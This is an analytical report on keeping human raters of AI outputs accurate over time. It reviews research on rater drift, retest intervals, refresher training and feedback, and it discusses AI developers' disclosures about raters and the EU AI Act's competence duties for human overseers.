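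The mix of high- and low-scoring essays didn't necessarily match what raters normally see, and accuracy may have depended on the type of question. ETS also stands to save money if its raters calibrate less often. For AI data collection, the main limit is that the raters were experienced, and someone who learned a rubric last week might forget it sooner. Three days is also a small part of a six-month project.

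Time away from scoring seems to matter more. *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) modeled how GRE raters' accuracy related to the time they spent on each response, the number of days they had scored in a row and the number of days since their last session. In operational scoring, raters were less accurate after longer gaps.

Forgetting is the obvious explanation when raters are less accurate after a break, but a rater who was away for another job may also be distracted on returning. Either way, it makes sense to retest raters when they come back. To decide how long an absence should trigger a test, a project can compare its raters' accuracy on hidden gold items after breaks of different lengths.

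Raters can also lose what they learned if they rarely use it. West and colleagues consider retraining especially desirable in long studies where raters seldom administer the scale. *Consensus Guidelines for Improving Quality of Assessment and Training for Neuromuscular Diseases* (Duong, Krosschell and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a new evaluator who trained three months ago and has not yet assessed a patient in the trial. An AI developer could face the same problem if raters finish training before the first batch of answers is ready.

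### Three years of retests in Ontario

Data from Ontario include much longer intervals. Children's mental health organizations there use the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale (CAFAS). Practitioners rate how badly a child's problems affect eight areas, such as school and home life, giving each area 0, 10, 20 or 30 points. The total runs from 0 to 240.

Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012), in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, followed 315 practitioners who had attended two-day workshops with a central training team. To become certified, they had to rate ten written case histories and match the expert score at least 80% of the time on every scale. Those who fell short could rate additional cases. One year and three years later, practitioners rated ten more cases. The table shows the average correlation between their scores and the experts'.

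| Scale | At certification (315 people) | After 1 year (315) | After 3 years (193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 |
| School | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.982 |
| Behavior toward others | 0.953 | 0.885 | 0.945 |
| Self-harm | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.977 |
| Thinking problems | 0.983 | 0.963 | 0.962 |

The total score barely changed. Scores on the behavior scale dropped more after one year, but the drop had almost disappeared by the third year, so the cases in the first retest may have been harder to rate on that scale. Barwick and colleagues warn that some of the changes may be due to chance, because they ran so many statistical tests. They concluded that Ontario could retest practitioners less often and moved from annual retests to one every two years.

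These figures can't show whether practitioners became more severe or more lenient, because raising or lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. Suppose the experts give three children totals of 40, 80 and 120, and a practitioner gives them 60, 100 and 140. The correlation is 1, even though every practitioner score is 20 points too high. Agreement with the expert scores, which Ontario used for its pass mark, would reveal most such shifts, but Barwick and colleagues don't report how many practitioners failed a retest. The average difference between practitioners' totals and the experts' would have shown a shift directly.

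The data also leave out people who may have drifted. By the third year, 122 of the 315 practitioners were missing. They had more education on average than those who stayed, so they weren't obviously the weaker raters, but nobody knows how they would have scored. The original sample may have left people out too. All 315 completed the one-year retest, compared with 61% of the 1,889 certified practitioners outside the study. Chance can't explain that difference, so the sample probably came from people who had already kept up their certification.

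The results also don't show what happens to raters who go three years without a test. The second retest came two years after the first, and Ontario required annual retests at the time, so many practitioners may have taken another in between. Each retest could have refreshed their knowledge of the scale.

Rating written cases is also easier than rating real ones. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for real case data. The practitioners also knew they were taking a test, and knowing this made Taplin and Reid's students more careful. The CAFAS data are therefore reasonable evidence that people who keep using a scale, and keep taking tests on it, can still apply it when asked, but weak evidence about the scores they give in routine work.

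### Intervals in clinical studies

Clinical researchers often retest raters more frequently than Ontario did. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* (Peters, Hardy and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which research workers interview patients about their symptoms. Before starting, each worker must agree with the trial coordinators' ratings of training videos more than 80% of the time. A coordinator then also rates the worker's recorded interviews until agreement again exceeds 80%. The trial repeats both checks every four to six months to limit drift.

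Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning*, had raters at two clinics repeat a reliability exercise after every 20 new participants at their site rather than at fixed intervals. The exercise used written and video cases. Staff from the two sites also met once a year to reduce drift. The study includes 246 patients who entered the clinics over five years. If each clinic recruited half of them, raters would have repeated the exercise about every ten months.

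Neither paper gives evidence for its interval, and other researchers have made quite different choices for similar work. In two trials of arm and hand treatment after a stroke, therapists had to pass tests to keep assessing patients. *Interdisciplinary Comprehensive Arm Rehabilitation Evaluation (ICARE)* required retesting at least every six months and 90% mastery for certification, while *Efficacy of contralaterally controlled functional electrical stimulation* required retesting every year and a score above 95%.

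Anderson, Klein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training and Certifying Users of the NIHSS* that raters had to recertify every year on this widely used stroke scale, although no data supported that frequency. According to CorHealth Ontario's *NIHSS Stroke Scale Training Options* (2023), there was still no standard interval for recertification, and hospitals had to choose their own.

The clinical intervals therefore seem to rest mostly on custom and convenience. They may suit the studies that use them, but an AI developer has little reason to copy them. A clinical rater who assesses a few patients a month might rate 20 people between tests, while a full-time rater comparing chatbot answers could label thousands of pairs. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning raters to different retest intervals and comparing their accuracy on hidden gold items.

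### Choosing an interval

Without such an experiment, a developer can still estimate a sensible retesting interval by weighing the cost of tests against the number of wrong labels collected before a test reveals the problem.

A rater who spends 12 minutes on each pair of answers labels 40 pairs a day, or 10,000 in a working year of 50 weeks. Suppose that once a year, at an unpredictable time, the rater starts to misread one clause, and that this makes one label in ten wrong. The recertification test has 20 items and takes half a day, and we assume for now that it always catches the misreading. On average, the misreading begins halfway between two tests. With a test every ten weeks, the rater therefore labels another 1,000 pairs before the next test and gets 100 of them wrong.

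| Time between tests | Test items per year | Spoiled labels per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (400 pairs) | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| 10 weeks (2,000 pairs) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 25 weeks (5,000 pairs) | 40 | 250 | 290 |
| 50 weeks (10,000 pairs) | 20 | 500 | 520 |

If a spoiled label costs as much as a test item, ten weeks is the best interval. In general, the best number of pairs between tests is

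n = √(2Nc / s)

where N is the number of pairs a rater labels, on average, between one change of reading and the next, c is the number of test items and s is the share of labels the change spoils. Here n = √(2 × 10,000 × 20 / 0.1) = 2,000. If a spoiled label costs four times as much as a test item, because someone has to find and replace it, the best interval falls by half, to five weeks.

The developer has to guess N and s at first, but because the formula takes a square root, wrong guesses don't change the best interval much. If raters change how they interpret the rubric half as often as expected, the best interval rises only from 10 weeks to 14.

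Real tests miss some misreadings, even with extra items and a minimum score for each important clause. If such a test catches the misreading 80% of the time, the average delay before detection grows from half the interval between tests to three quarters of it, and the best interval shrinks to about eight weeks.

Frequent testing also fails good raters by chance. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a rater with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 20% chance of failing at least one of five tests in a year, and about a 67% chance if tested every two weeks. Giving raters who fail a second test with new items removes most of these false alarms. With five testing occasions a year, the same rater would have less than a 1% chance of failing both tests on any of them. A rater whose accuracy had fallen to 70% would fail both about 58% of the time on each occasion.

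### Calendar or triggers

Retesting raters after specific events works better than retesting on a schedule when the developer can see what is likely to change their labeling. Raters can take the test before they resume work after a long break or start using a new version of the rubric, so no labels are lost while the project waits for the next scheduled test. *Quality Control Measures over 30 Years in a Multicenter Clinical Study* reports that staff in a long-running diabetes study certify before the study introduces a new measurement, and that the study recommends recertification for anyone who has been away for three years or more. Three years would be far too long for most AI projects, because the rubric and the models may have changed several times by then.

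Many changes have no visible cause, so a project also needs to look for them. In *A randomized controlled trial to compare the effects of time-restricted eating*, a trial of two diets for people with bipolar disorder, researchers plan to review randomly chosen interview recordings every month and retrain assessors only if they find drift. An AI project can do something similar with hidden gold items. If one item in twenty is gold, the running chart described earlier takes about 1,460 items to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. In the example above, that means about 146 spoiled labels, roughly as many as with a scheduled test every 15 weeks. The gold items would cost far more than those tests, but a project that already uses them to catch careless raters can also use them to decide when to retest, at no extra cost.

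When the chart raises an alarm, a recertification test can serve as the announced test that helps tell carelessness from misunderstanding.

Developers would do best to retest raters after breaks and rubric changes, and also at a longer fixed interval. If half of all misreadings begin at a break or rubric change, the best fixed interval in the example rises from 10 weeks to about 14. The fixed-interval tests are still worth keeping, because ordinary gold items may seldom test the clause that a rater has misread.

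It is also better to count that interval in labels than in weeks. At 12 minutes a pair, 2,000 labels take ten weeks, but the students who labeled Setswana tweets at 9 seconds each could have reached that number in five hours. Testing them twice a day would make little sense, since people probably don't change their reading of a rubric that quickly. A project can set a minimum time between tests when the work is this fast, and a maximum when raters work only occasionally.

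## Refresher training and feedback: which errors they correct

Refresher training means teaching the rubric again to raters who are already at work. For example, a rater who fails a retest because they misread a clause needs someone to teach them that clause again. The training can take several forms, each suited to a different cause of error.

### What each form assumes

The easiest refresher is to have everyone reread the rubric. This can help raters who have forgotten the text or missed a revision, but it won't help the strict rater in the egg example, who will interpret "minor" the same way again.

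Worked examples with reasons suit raters who know the rubric's wording but not where the boundary lies. A trainer could show the egg and train items together and explain why the fuller answer is better in one and worse in the other. With only the labels, raters would have to guess what separates the two cases.

In individual feedback, a trainer goes through a rater's own mistakes with them. The assumption is that the mistakes follow a pattern the rater hasn't noticed, such as a preference for longer answers. But a rater who is told only that their scores run half a point low can add half a point to everything without learning which criterion they misapplied.

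Group discussion of hard cases is based on the assumption that raters interpret the rubric differently, or that the rubric has a gap, and that talking will lead them to the right answer.

None of these forms addresses tiredness or overload. In *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes*, a study of people rating professors' performance, training made ratings more accurate and moved participants' idea of a good professor toward the standard they had been taught, but doing several tasks at once made ratings less accurate. Overloaded raters need a lighter load, even if they know the standard well.

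### Thirteen weeks of expert feedback

*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed record of feedback during an annotation project. Two teams of professional annotators searched memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language (emotionally charged wording), name calling and smears. They began with written guidelines, a video tutorial and a practice set. Two annotators then labeled each meme separately, first from its text alone and then from the whole image, and met with a consolidator to agree on a final list of techniques.

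Each week, an expert in argumentation relabeled about 100 of the finished memes and counted the errors for each technique. The expert then met with the annotators and consolidators to go over the errors and answer questions about hard cases. The expert checked 1,360 of the 9,000 memes that the larger team labeled over 13 weeks, and 301 of the 1,000 that the smaller team labeled.

| Type of error | What happened | Number |
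|---|---|---|
| Missed | The expert found a technique that the team had not listed | 1,102 |
| Incorrect | The team listed a technique that the expert considered absent | 706 |
| Substituted | Both marked the same stretch of text but named different techniques | 193 |

Agreement among the larger team's annotators was a poor guide to correctness. Bassi and colleagues found only low, non-significant correlations between the team's weekly internal agreement and its agreement with the expert. But with 13 weekly values, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

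The larger team made significantly more errors in the first week, before it had received any feedback, than in week 3, week 4 or all later weeks combined. Incorrect labels were usually rare, but they jumped for a few techniques in weeks 3 and 7 and fell again soon after the expert discussed them. Missed labels remained common, especially for loaded language, name calling and smears. The smaller team showed similar patterns.

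### Were the incorrect labels misunderstandings?

Bassi and colleagues infer that annotators choose incorrect labels because they misunderstand the definitions, which an expert can explain. They think annotators miss labels because they do not notice the manipulation, perhaps due to overload, wandering attention or a different interpretation of the meme.

The study had no control group, a limitation noted in the paper, so the falls in incorrect labels are weak evidence that the meetings helped. The annotators were also gaining practice, and an unusually bad week tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even without a meeting. A batch of memes that happened to contain many slogans could also produce a peak in errors that disappeared with the next batch.

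The error categories also don't match the proposed causes. Bassi and colleagues describe an incorrect label as one where the annotator senses manipulation but misnames it. Yet the 706 incorrect labels include any technique the annotator marked that the expert considered absent, even if the expert saw no manipulation. Substitutions fit the description better, but the researchers could count them only in text, where they could compare the marked passages. In images, if an annotator chose "smears" and the expert chose "name calling", the mistake counted as one incorrect label and one missed label, so some of the missed labels must be naming errors too.

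A misunderstanding can also cause an annotator to keep missing the same technique, a pattern like the one the expert observed. Someone who thinks loaded language means only insults will miss emotional praise every week, however alert they are.

To find out why an annotator missed a technique, an expert could point to the passage and see whether the annotator can name the technique without help. An annotator who still sees nothing to label probably reads the definition too narrowly.

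A project could also test the feedback without a second team. Each week, the expert would pick 11 of the 22 techniques at random to discuss and leave the others until the following week. Practice should reduce errors on both halves about equally, so a larger drop on the discussed half would suggest that the discussion worked. Some lessons might carry over to similar techniques, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

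Adding a second annotator may reduce overlooked items more than further training does. Single annotators' agreement with the expert, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 over the weeks, while the consolidated labels reached 0.46 to 0.61. If each annotator independently overlooks half of the techniques in a meme, both will overlook only a quarter of them, so pooling two lists could account for part of the gain even if the annotators learned nothing from their discussion. Similarly, a rater who never notices the wrong boiling point in answer A would benefit more from an instruction to check every number than from another explanation of "minor".

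### When to bring in the expert

Because expert time is expensive, Bassi and colleagues built a model of when to schedule it. Let p be the probability that one of the team's decisions is wrong after consolidation. The expert checks M decisions, finds Z errors and discusses them with the team. The error rate then becomes

p_new = p / (1 + bZ)

where b represents how much the team learns from each discussed error. In their example, b is 0.00046 and M is 362, which corresponds to about 100 memes. If p is 0.8, the expert should find about 0.8 × 362 ≈ 290 errors, and the error rate falls to 0.8 / (1 + 0.00046 × 290) ≈ 0.71.

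Later sessions reduce the error rate less, because the expert finds fewer errors to discuss. If the expert finds the expected number of errors in every session, 1/p rises by bM ≈ 0.167 each time. The error rate then takes seven or eight sessions to fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and another 15 to fall to 0.2.

The model balances these gains against costs. If each undetected error costs 5 and each session costs 150, a team with an error rate of 0.8 should make 294 decisions, or label about 80 memes, before the expert checks another batch. Bassi and colleagues estimate that the model's schedule would have cut the cost by about 14%, from 5,469 to 4,716. They warn against taking the comparison literally because it depends on the learning formula and nobody has repeated the project with the new schedule.

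The most important thing the formula leaves out is forgetting. Its error rate can never rise, but the team's actual error rate jumped at the seventh and eleventh sessions. Suppose that between sessions the team slips a tenth of the way back toward its original error rate of 0.8. The table shows the resulting error rate right after each session.

| Sessions so far | No forgetting | Some forgetting |
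|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

If the team forgets between sessions, the error rate never falls below about 0.44, no matter how many sessions the expert holds. Once the rate levels off, each session only restores what the team has lost since the last one, so it would be a mistake to stop the sessions because the labels no longer improve.

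The formula also treats all errors alike. A hundred mistakes on one definition teach as much as a hundred mistakes on twenty definitions, and missed labels respond to feedback as readily as incorrect ones. Bassi and colleagues plan to separate the two in a later version. Nor does the model limit how much a team can absorb in one meeting. Discussing 290 errors at a minute each would take almost five hours. A formula in which every discussed error helps also can't produce the U-shaped learning curve in *How do raters learn to rate?*

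Another problem is the model's discounting of later costs. The model assumes an endless project, so it reduces later costs by 0.1% for each unsupervised decision to keep the total finite. An error 1,000 unsupervised decisions ahead, or about 270 memes, counts only 37% as much as one made today. But early teaching helps mainly by reducing later errors, and the larger team had 9,000 memes to label. A project of that length should probably hold more of its sessions early than in the model's schedule.

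### Trials with a comparison group

Only a comparison group can separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, and the planned comparison in the Golden State Examination failed. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to four groups for a related task, writing multiple-choice questions about short passages. One group only wrote questions, and another also explained each question. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three rounds. After each round, these workers received feedback and the top 80% went on to the next.

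Experts graded the questions in one of these groups. In the other, crowdworkers took over the grading after the first round. Workers learned from the feedback how difficult and creative their questions were compared with the average, how many were ambiguous, and which had scored best and worst.

Nangia and colleagues wanted questions that people could answer but AI models could not. On questions where all the human answers agreed, people outscored the language model RoBERTa by 7.0 percentage points on questions from the group that only wrote questions, 9.7 on those from the group with crowdworker grading and 13.9 on those from the group with expert grading. When grading, experts agreed with each other more than crowdworkers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, compared with 0.33). In the group with crowdworker grading, the questions became harder mainly after the first round, the only one that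 experts graded.

These results concern the difficulty of the questions workers wrote, so they don't show that feedback makes labels more accurate. The trial also combined teaching, feedback and selection. Only 20% of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial qualified for the final round, so the harder questions may have come mostly from keeping the best writers. To isolate the effect of feedback, a project would have to give it to a random half of its raters and keep everyone in both halves.

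Results from the group that wrote explanations suggest that raters may not learn much by justifying their choices. In a sample of 100 explanations, 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of these were trivial. The group's questions were no harder than those of the group that only wrote questions, at least where all the human answers agreed. Raters may need a reason to take such explanations seriously, such as knowing that a trainer will read and discuss them.

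Research on scoring provides better evidence about accuracy. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (2020), from the testing organization ETS, reports two experiments with newly trained raters. Some received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, either as a written explanation of the correct score or as a structured form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Feedback made raters more accurate, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation.

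Both kinds of feedback included reasons, so the comparison can't show how much the reasons helped beyond the correct score alone. ETS kept the cost down by assembling the feedback from existing scores and comments, but if the people who supplied them shared a misreading, the new raters would learn it too.

Practice also seems to help. *Rater training* examined the separate parts of frame-of-reference training, which gives people who assess others' performance a common standard. Making practice ratings improved accuracy compared with a carefully designed control group, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. A refresher session should therefore have raters label new items instead of only listening to a trainer. Davis (2014), who followed 20 raters of spoken English before and after training, found that the better raters went back to the scored examples more often. Careful people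 may both rate better and check the examples more, but keeping the examples available takes almost no effort.

Raters may learn some distinctions more easily than others. *Beyond rating accuracy*, an analysis of four studies of frame-of-reference training, found that the training was most effective for identifying poor performance. If this also applies to AI outputs, training would help raters most in identifying plainly bad answers, which become rarer as models improve.

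### How long the effects last

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, tested whether improvements last. They randomly assigned 93 people with no rating experience to receive no individual feedback, one round or two rounds. Both feedback groups became less extreme in their severity or leniency than the control group. Raters who had two rounds also showed less misfit than those who had one, meaning their scores departed less from the pattern a Rasch model predicts.

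Raters with two rounds of feedback kept their improvement in severity, while those with one round kept their improvement in misfit. The second round doesn't seem to have simply made learning more durable, because then it should have helped with both. The trial is good evidence that feedback can change how novices score, but it does not clearly show how many rounds a project needs.

Lumley and McNamara suggested in 1995 that the effects of rater training might not last. *Investigating the effect of classroom-based feedback on speaking assessment* tested this with 20 teachers of English in Iran, who scored students' speaking before training, immediately afterward and two months later. The training included practice, group discussion and individual feedback on their earlier scores. Scoring improved after the training, more among new raters than experienced ones, but the study concluded that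 the gains might not last and that raters need continued training. It had no untrained group, and the raters scored different students in each phase, so some of the change may not have come from the training.

Retraining can also improve one aspect of scoring while worsening another. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, 11 primary school teachers ranked students more consistently after training that combined basic concepts, individual feedback and discussion, but they differed more in how severely they scored. For an AI developer, this could mean better pairwise comparisons but scores that are less comparable between raters.

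For raters who work from home, online retraining may work about as well as face-to-face retraining. *Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007) compared the two methods in two groups of eight raters. Both methods brought raters closer together in severity, and the online version may have worked slightly better. Both groups received training, so the study can't show how much they would have converged without it. In *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment* (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues, 2007), eight raters trained themselves online on writing samples with established scores, and the gains were marginal.

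The longest stated follow-up in these studies is two months, and none of the studies followed people comparing AI answers. A project can measure how long the effect of retraining lasts by testing raters on new items that depend on the retaught clause, once right after the session and again several weeks later. The second test should use hidden gold items, because raters may revise for an announced test.

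### Agreement from discussion

Group discussion can bring raters together on the wrong reading, and so produce the consensual drift that it is supposed to prevent.

In this example, groups of five raters discuss the word "minor" until everyone adopts the majority's reading. The first column of the table gives each rater's chance of starting with the intended reading, and the table shows the results for items that depend on this word.

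| Chance of starting with the intended reading | Correct labels before | Correct labels after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 52% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 52% | 100% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, so a manager who measures only agreement can't tell whether the discussion helped or did harm.

A trainer can anchor the discussion to gold items, whose labels the rubric's writers fixed in advance. Raters first label a hard item alone and write down their reasons. They compare reasons, and then the trainer reveals the gold label and explains which clause of the rubric decides it. Even if most raters have settled on a reading that is too strict, they will learn at the meeting that it is wrong. Afterward, everyone labels new items without consulting the others.

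This answers most of the objection, if the gold labels are right. The results from Bassi's project are consistent with this reply. The consolidators attended the expert's weekly meetings, and the consolidated labels were much closer to the expert's than individual labels were. But the expert was checking the consolidated labels and may have been influenced by them, and pooling two lists would have helped even without the meetings.

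Anchoring can also end a useful argument too early. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a two-month program in which 13 novice raters practiced on writing samples and discussed them every week. Their discussions led to a revised rating scale and higher agreement. If a trainer had treated the first version as settled, the raters might have learned to apply a flawed rule consistently. When several raters reject a gold label for the same reason, the trainer should report it to the rubric's writers before teaching the label to anyone else.

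Anchored discussions also use up gold items, so the project needs to prepare separate sets for teaching and testing.

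## What AI developers report and what the law asks of human overseers

Tests, hidden checks and refresher sessions cost money and take experts' time, and outsiders can't see which ones a project uses unless its staff publish the details. AI developers have described how they choose raters in much more detail than how they keep those raters' understanding of the rubric current.

### Three early preference projects

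In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had raters compare pairs of summaries and trained them to agree closely with the researchers' judgments. Most pairs went to a single rater, but 10 to 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, and the researchers used disagreements on those items to give feedback. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A rater who disagreed with a researcher on a quarter of the pairs had therefore not necessarily misunderstood the instructions, because researchers disagreed with one another about as often.

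OpenAI screened applicants before hiring about 40 of them as raters for InstructGPT. Among other tasks, applicants flagged sensitive content and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on both. The raters could then ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

The separate group of raters who produced no training data had not taken this screening test, yet they agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have labeled different material, but it provides no evidence that screening made raters agree with one another more. Screening may still have selected people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers.

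Meta gave applicants for the Llama 2 project four tests, covering language skills, sensitive topics, answer grading and answer writing. The grading test had 31 items, and applicants passed if they matched the Meta team on more than 26. By the calculation used for other entrance tests, a rater with a true accuracy of 90% would pass about 81% of the time, and one with 80% about 23% of the time. The test was fairly strict, but applicants took it before they started work.

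| Project | Before the work | During the work | Repeated test | Renewed teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (OpenAI, 2020) | Training toward agreement with researchers | Shared items, comparison with researchers | None reported | Feedback on disagreements |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Screening test | Agreement between raters | None reported | Answers in a chat room, revised instructions |
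| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Four tests | Review of the answers raters wrote | None reported | None reported |

Recent projects have also disclosed more about selecting raters and cleaning labels than about retesting raters. Lv and colleagues required a master's degree, *When Empathy Misses the Goal* used a comprehension check, and Wang and colleagues discarded outlying labels. Discarding a label can improve a dataset, but it doesn't reveal whether the rater misread the rubric, so they may keep making the same mistake.

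A developer listed as "none reported" may still have retested its raters, or a contractor may have done so. A developer that hired raters through Appen's platform, for example, could be testing them with hidden items every day without mentioning it in a paper about a model.

### Not done or not reported

Klie and colleagues counted how often researchers report quality measures. They collected 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation, and recorded the measures each paper described.

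| Measure | Share of papers with manual annotation |
|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 52% |
| Separate validation of the labels | 41% |
| Entry requirement, such as a high approval rate | 26% |
| Pilot study | 22% |
| Qualification test | 18% |
| Annotator training | 18% |
| Removal of annotators | 13% |
| Control questions (gold items) | 9% |
| Feedback to annotators | 8% |

Entry requirements were more common than qualification tests. But in the summary evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, screening people by approval rate did little to keep out careless ones.

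These figures are minimums because Klie and colleagues counted only what papers stated. They assume that many more projects trained their annotators and gave them feedback, especially projects that employed contractors. If half of the projects that trained annotators did not report it, the true share would be 36% instead of 18%.

Researchers who published text datasets evidently seldom reported periodic retests, since the table has no row for them. Klie and colleagues extended their list of measures as they read, and they gave a row to one statistical method for combining labels even though only two papers used it. If one project in twenty had retested its annotators and half of those projects had reported it, the 314 papers would contain about eight mentions, probably enough for a separate row. Some mentions could have been counted under training or control questions, however.

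The survey is less informative about commercial preference data. Its sample dates from November 2022, before most of today's chatbots, and favors popular datasets from leading conferences. Klie and colleagues think this selection makes their figures optimistic. One author classified all the papers, going over them several times, so nobody measured whether a second reader would agree.

A developer could settle most of the uncertainty by stating in a few lines of each dataset paper how many raters took a repeated test, how many failed, what happened to their earlier labels, and how often the rubric changed. If raters were not retested, saying so would also be useful, because readers would not have to guess.

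### What raters have described

Raters' own accounts can reveal changes that developers leave out of their papers, although the people who speak to reporters may not be typical.

TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had changed the instructions for contract raters who assessed answers from its Gemini model. Until then, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

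A change like this can look like rater drift. Raters might understand the accuracy criterion as well as before but be unable to tell whether a proof is correct. If accuracy on technical prompts fell the following month, a manager might wrongly conclude that they had forgotten what "accurate" means, but another lesson on the rubric wouldn't help them. The manager can check whether the extra errors are concentrated on items with a note. If they are, the project should send those items to someone who knows the subject.

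Tests can also measure knowledge of a subject instead of knowledge of the rubric. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 employees, including a third of its data annotation team, according to The Decoder. Just before the cuts, xAI had required staff to take skills tests that were supposed to determine their future roles. Business Insider reported that workers had less than 24 hours to complete the tests, which covered subjects such as safety and STEM.

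xAI was therefore testing people who were already at work, but mainly to decide who should do what. A chemist could answer every chemistry question correctly and still treat a harmless slip in an answer as serious because they had misread the rubric. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. In the papers that Klie and colleagues surveyed, only one project reported training its experts, although even experts have to learn what a particular project means by its categories.

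Tests that put raters' jobs at risk may also make other checks less reliable. A rater who fears the next test has a reason to hide confusion about a clause, and may not want to contest a gold item that seems wrong. Managers would then lose an early sign that the rubric is unclear. They can reduce this risk by holding some tests only to find out what needs explaining, and telling raters so in advance.

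Asking raters whether they understand the instructions is no substitute for a test. When OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT raters, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, and the two raters of the egg item would probably say the same.

### Competence under the EU AI Act

Once an AI system is in use, someone may have to supervise it. A recruiter, for example, may review its ranking of job applicants and overrule it when it is wrong. Like raters, such overseers apply criteria for months and can misread them from the start or come to interpret them differently later.

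The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and for deployers, who use them professionally. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial consolidation by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of the relevant articles.

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. It now requires them to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, and explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

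In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explained the change by citing reports from companies and other stakeholders that a strict duty didn't suit every organization and created extra work, particularly for smaller firms. Even under the stricter wording, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidance saying that Article 4 did not oblige anyone to measure what employees know.

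Two other articles impose stricter duties, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Article 14 requires providers to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limitations, interpret its output and decide when to disregard it.

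None of the three articles mentions testing or retesting. By contrast, Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to document how often they will examine and test the system itself. It also requires written procedures for data labeling, which could cover the raters who produce a high-risk system's training data, but it doesn't require anyone to test those raters. The developer of an ordinary chatbot has no duty under this article.

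The oversight duties also start later than originally planned, because the amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025, in the softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
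| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Except for those intended for public authorities, systems already on the market on the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterward. If a private company starts using recruitment software in November 2027 and the software's design never changes significantly, the company may therefore never have a duty under Article 26 to assign a competent person to oversee it.

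### Does "necessary competence" imply a test?

A deployer could argue that Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not require tests of human overseers' understanding, because lawmakers could have written tests into the article and because they loosened the general duty on AI literacy when they revised the Act. A certificate of attendance and relevant professional experience might then be enough to comply.

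The stronger argument is that a deployer can't know whether an overseer has the necessary competence without evidence, and attendance at a course is poor evidence. The softer Article 4 doesn't settle the question, because it covers AI literacy in general, while Article 26 covers named people with a specific task. The duty also continues after the overseer starts work. A recruiter who was competent in January but has since forgotten when to overrule the system no longer has the competence Article 26 requires.

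This argument supports testing as a sensible way to comply, but it doesn't show that a court or regulator would require it. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could specify what counts as evidence. The European think tank interface has proposed a framework in which how much workers need to know about AI depends on how much they work with it and the consequences of that work, and in which employers have a way to measure that knowledge. The proposal is not an interpretation of the law.

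Article 14 already contains a list of abilities that a deployer could turn into test questions.

| Ability | Possible test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limitations | Pick out, from new cases, those the system is known to handle badly | Whether the overseer notices such a case in a busy queue |
| Stay aware of over-reliance on the system | Judge some cases with a wrong recommendation on the screen and similar ones without it | Whether the overseer resists the recommendation when nobody is testing |
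| Interpret the output | Explain what a given score means for the decision | Whether the overseer looks at the score |
| Decide when to disregard the output | Say whether to overrule the system after someone has pointed out the fault | Whether the overseer finds the fault unaided |

A factual question isn't always a sufficient test. With the second ability, for example, an overseer can define over-reliance perfectly and still accept whatever the system recommends.

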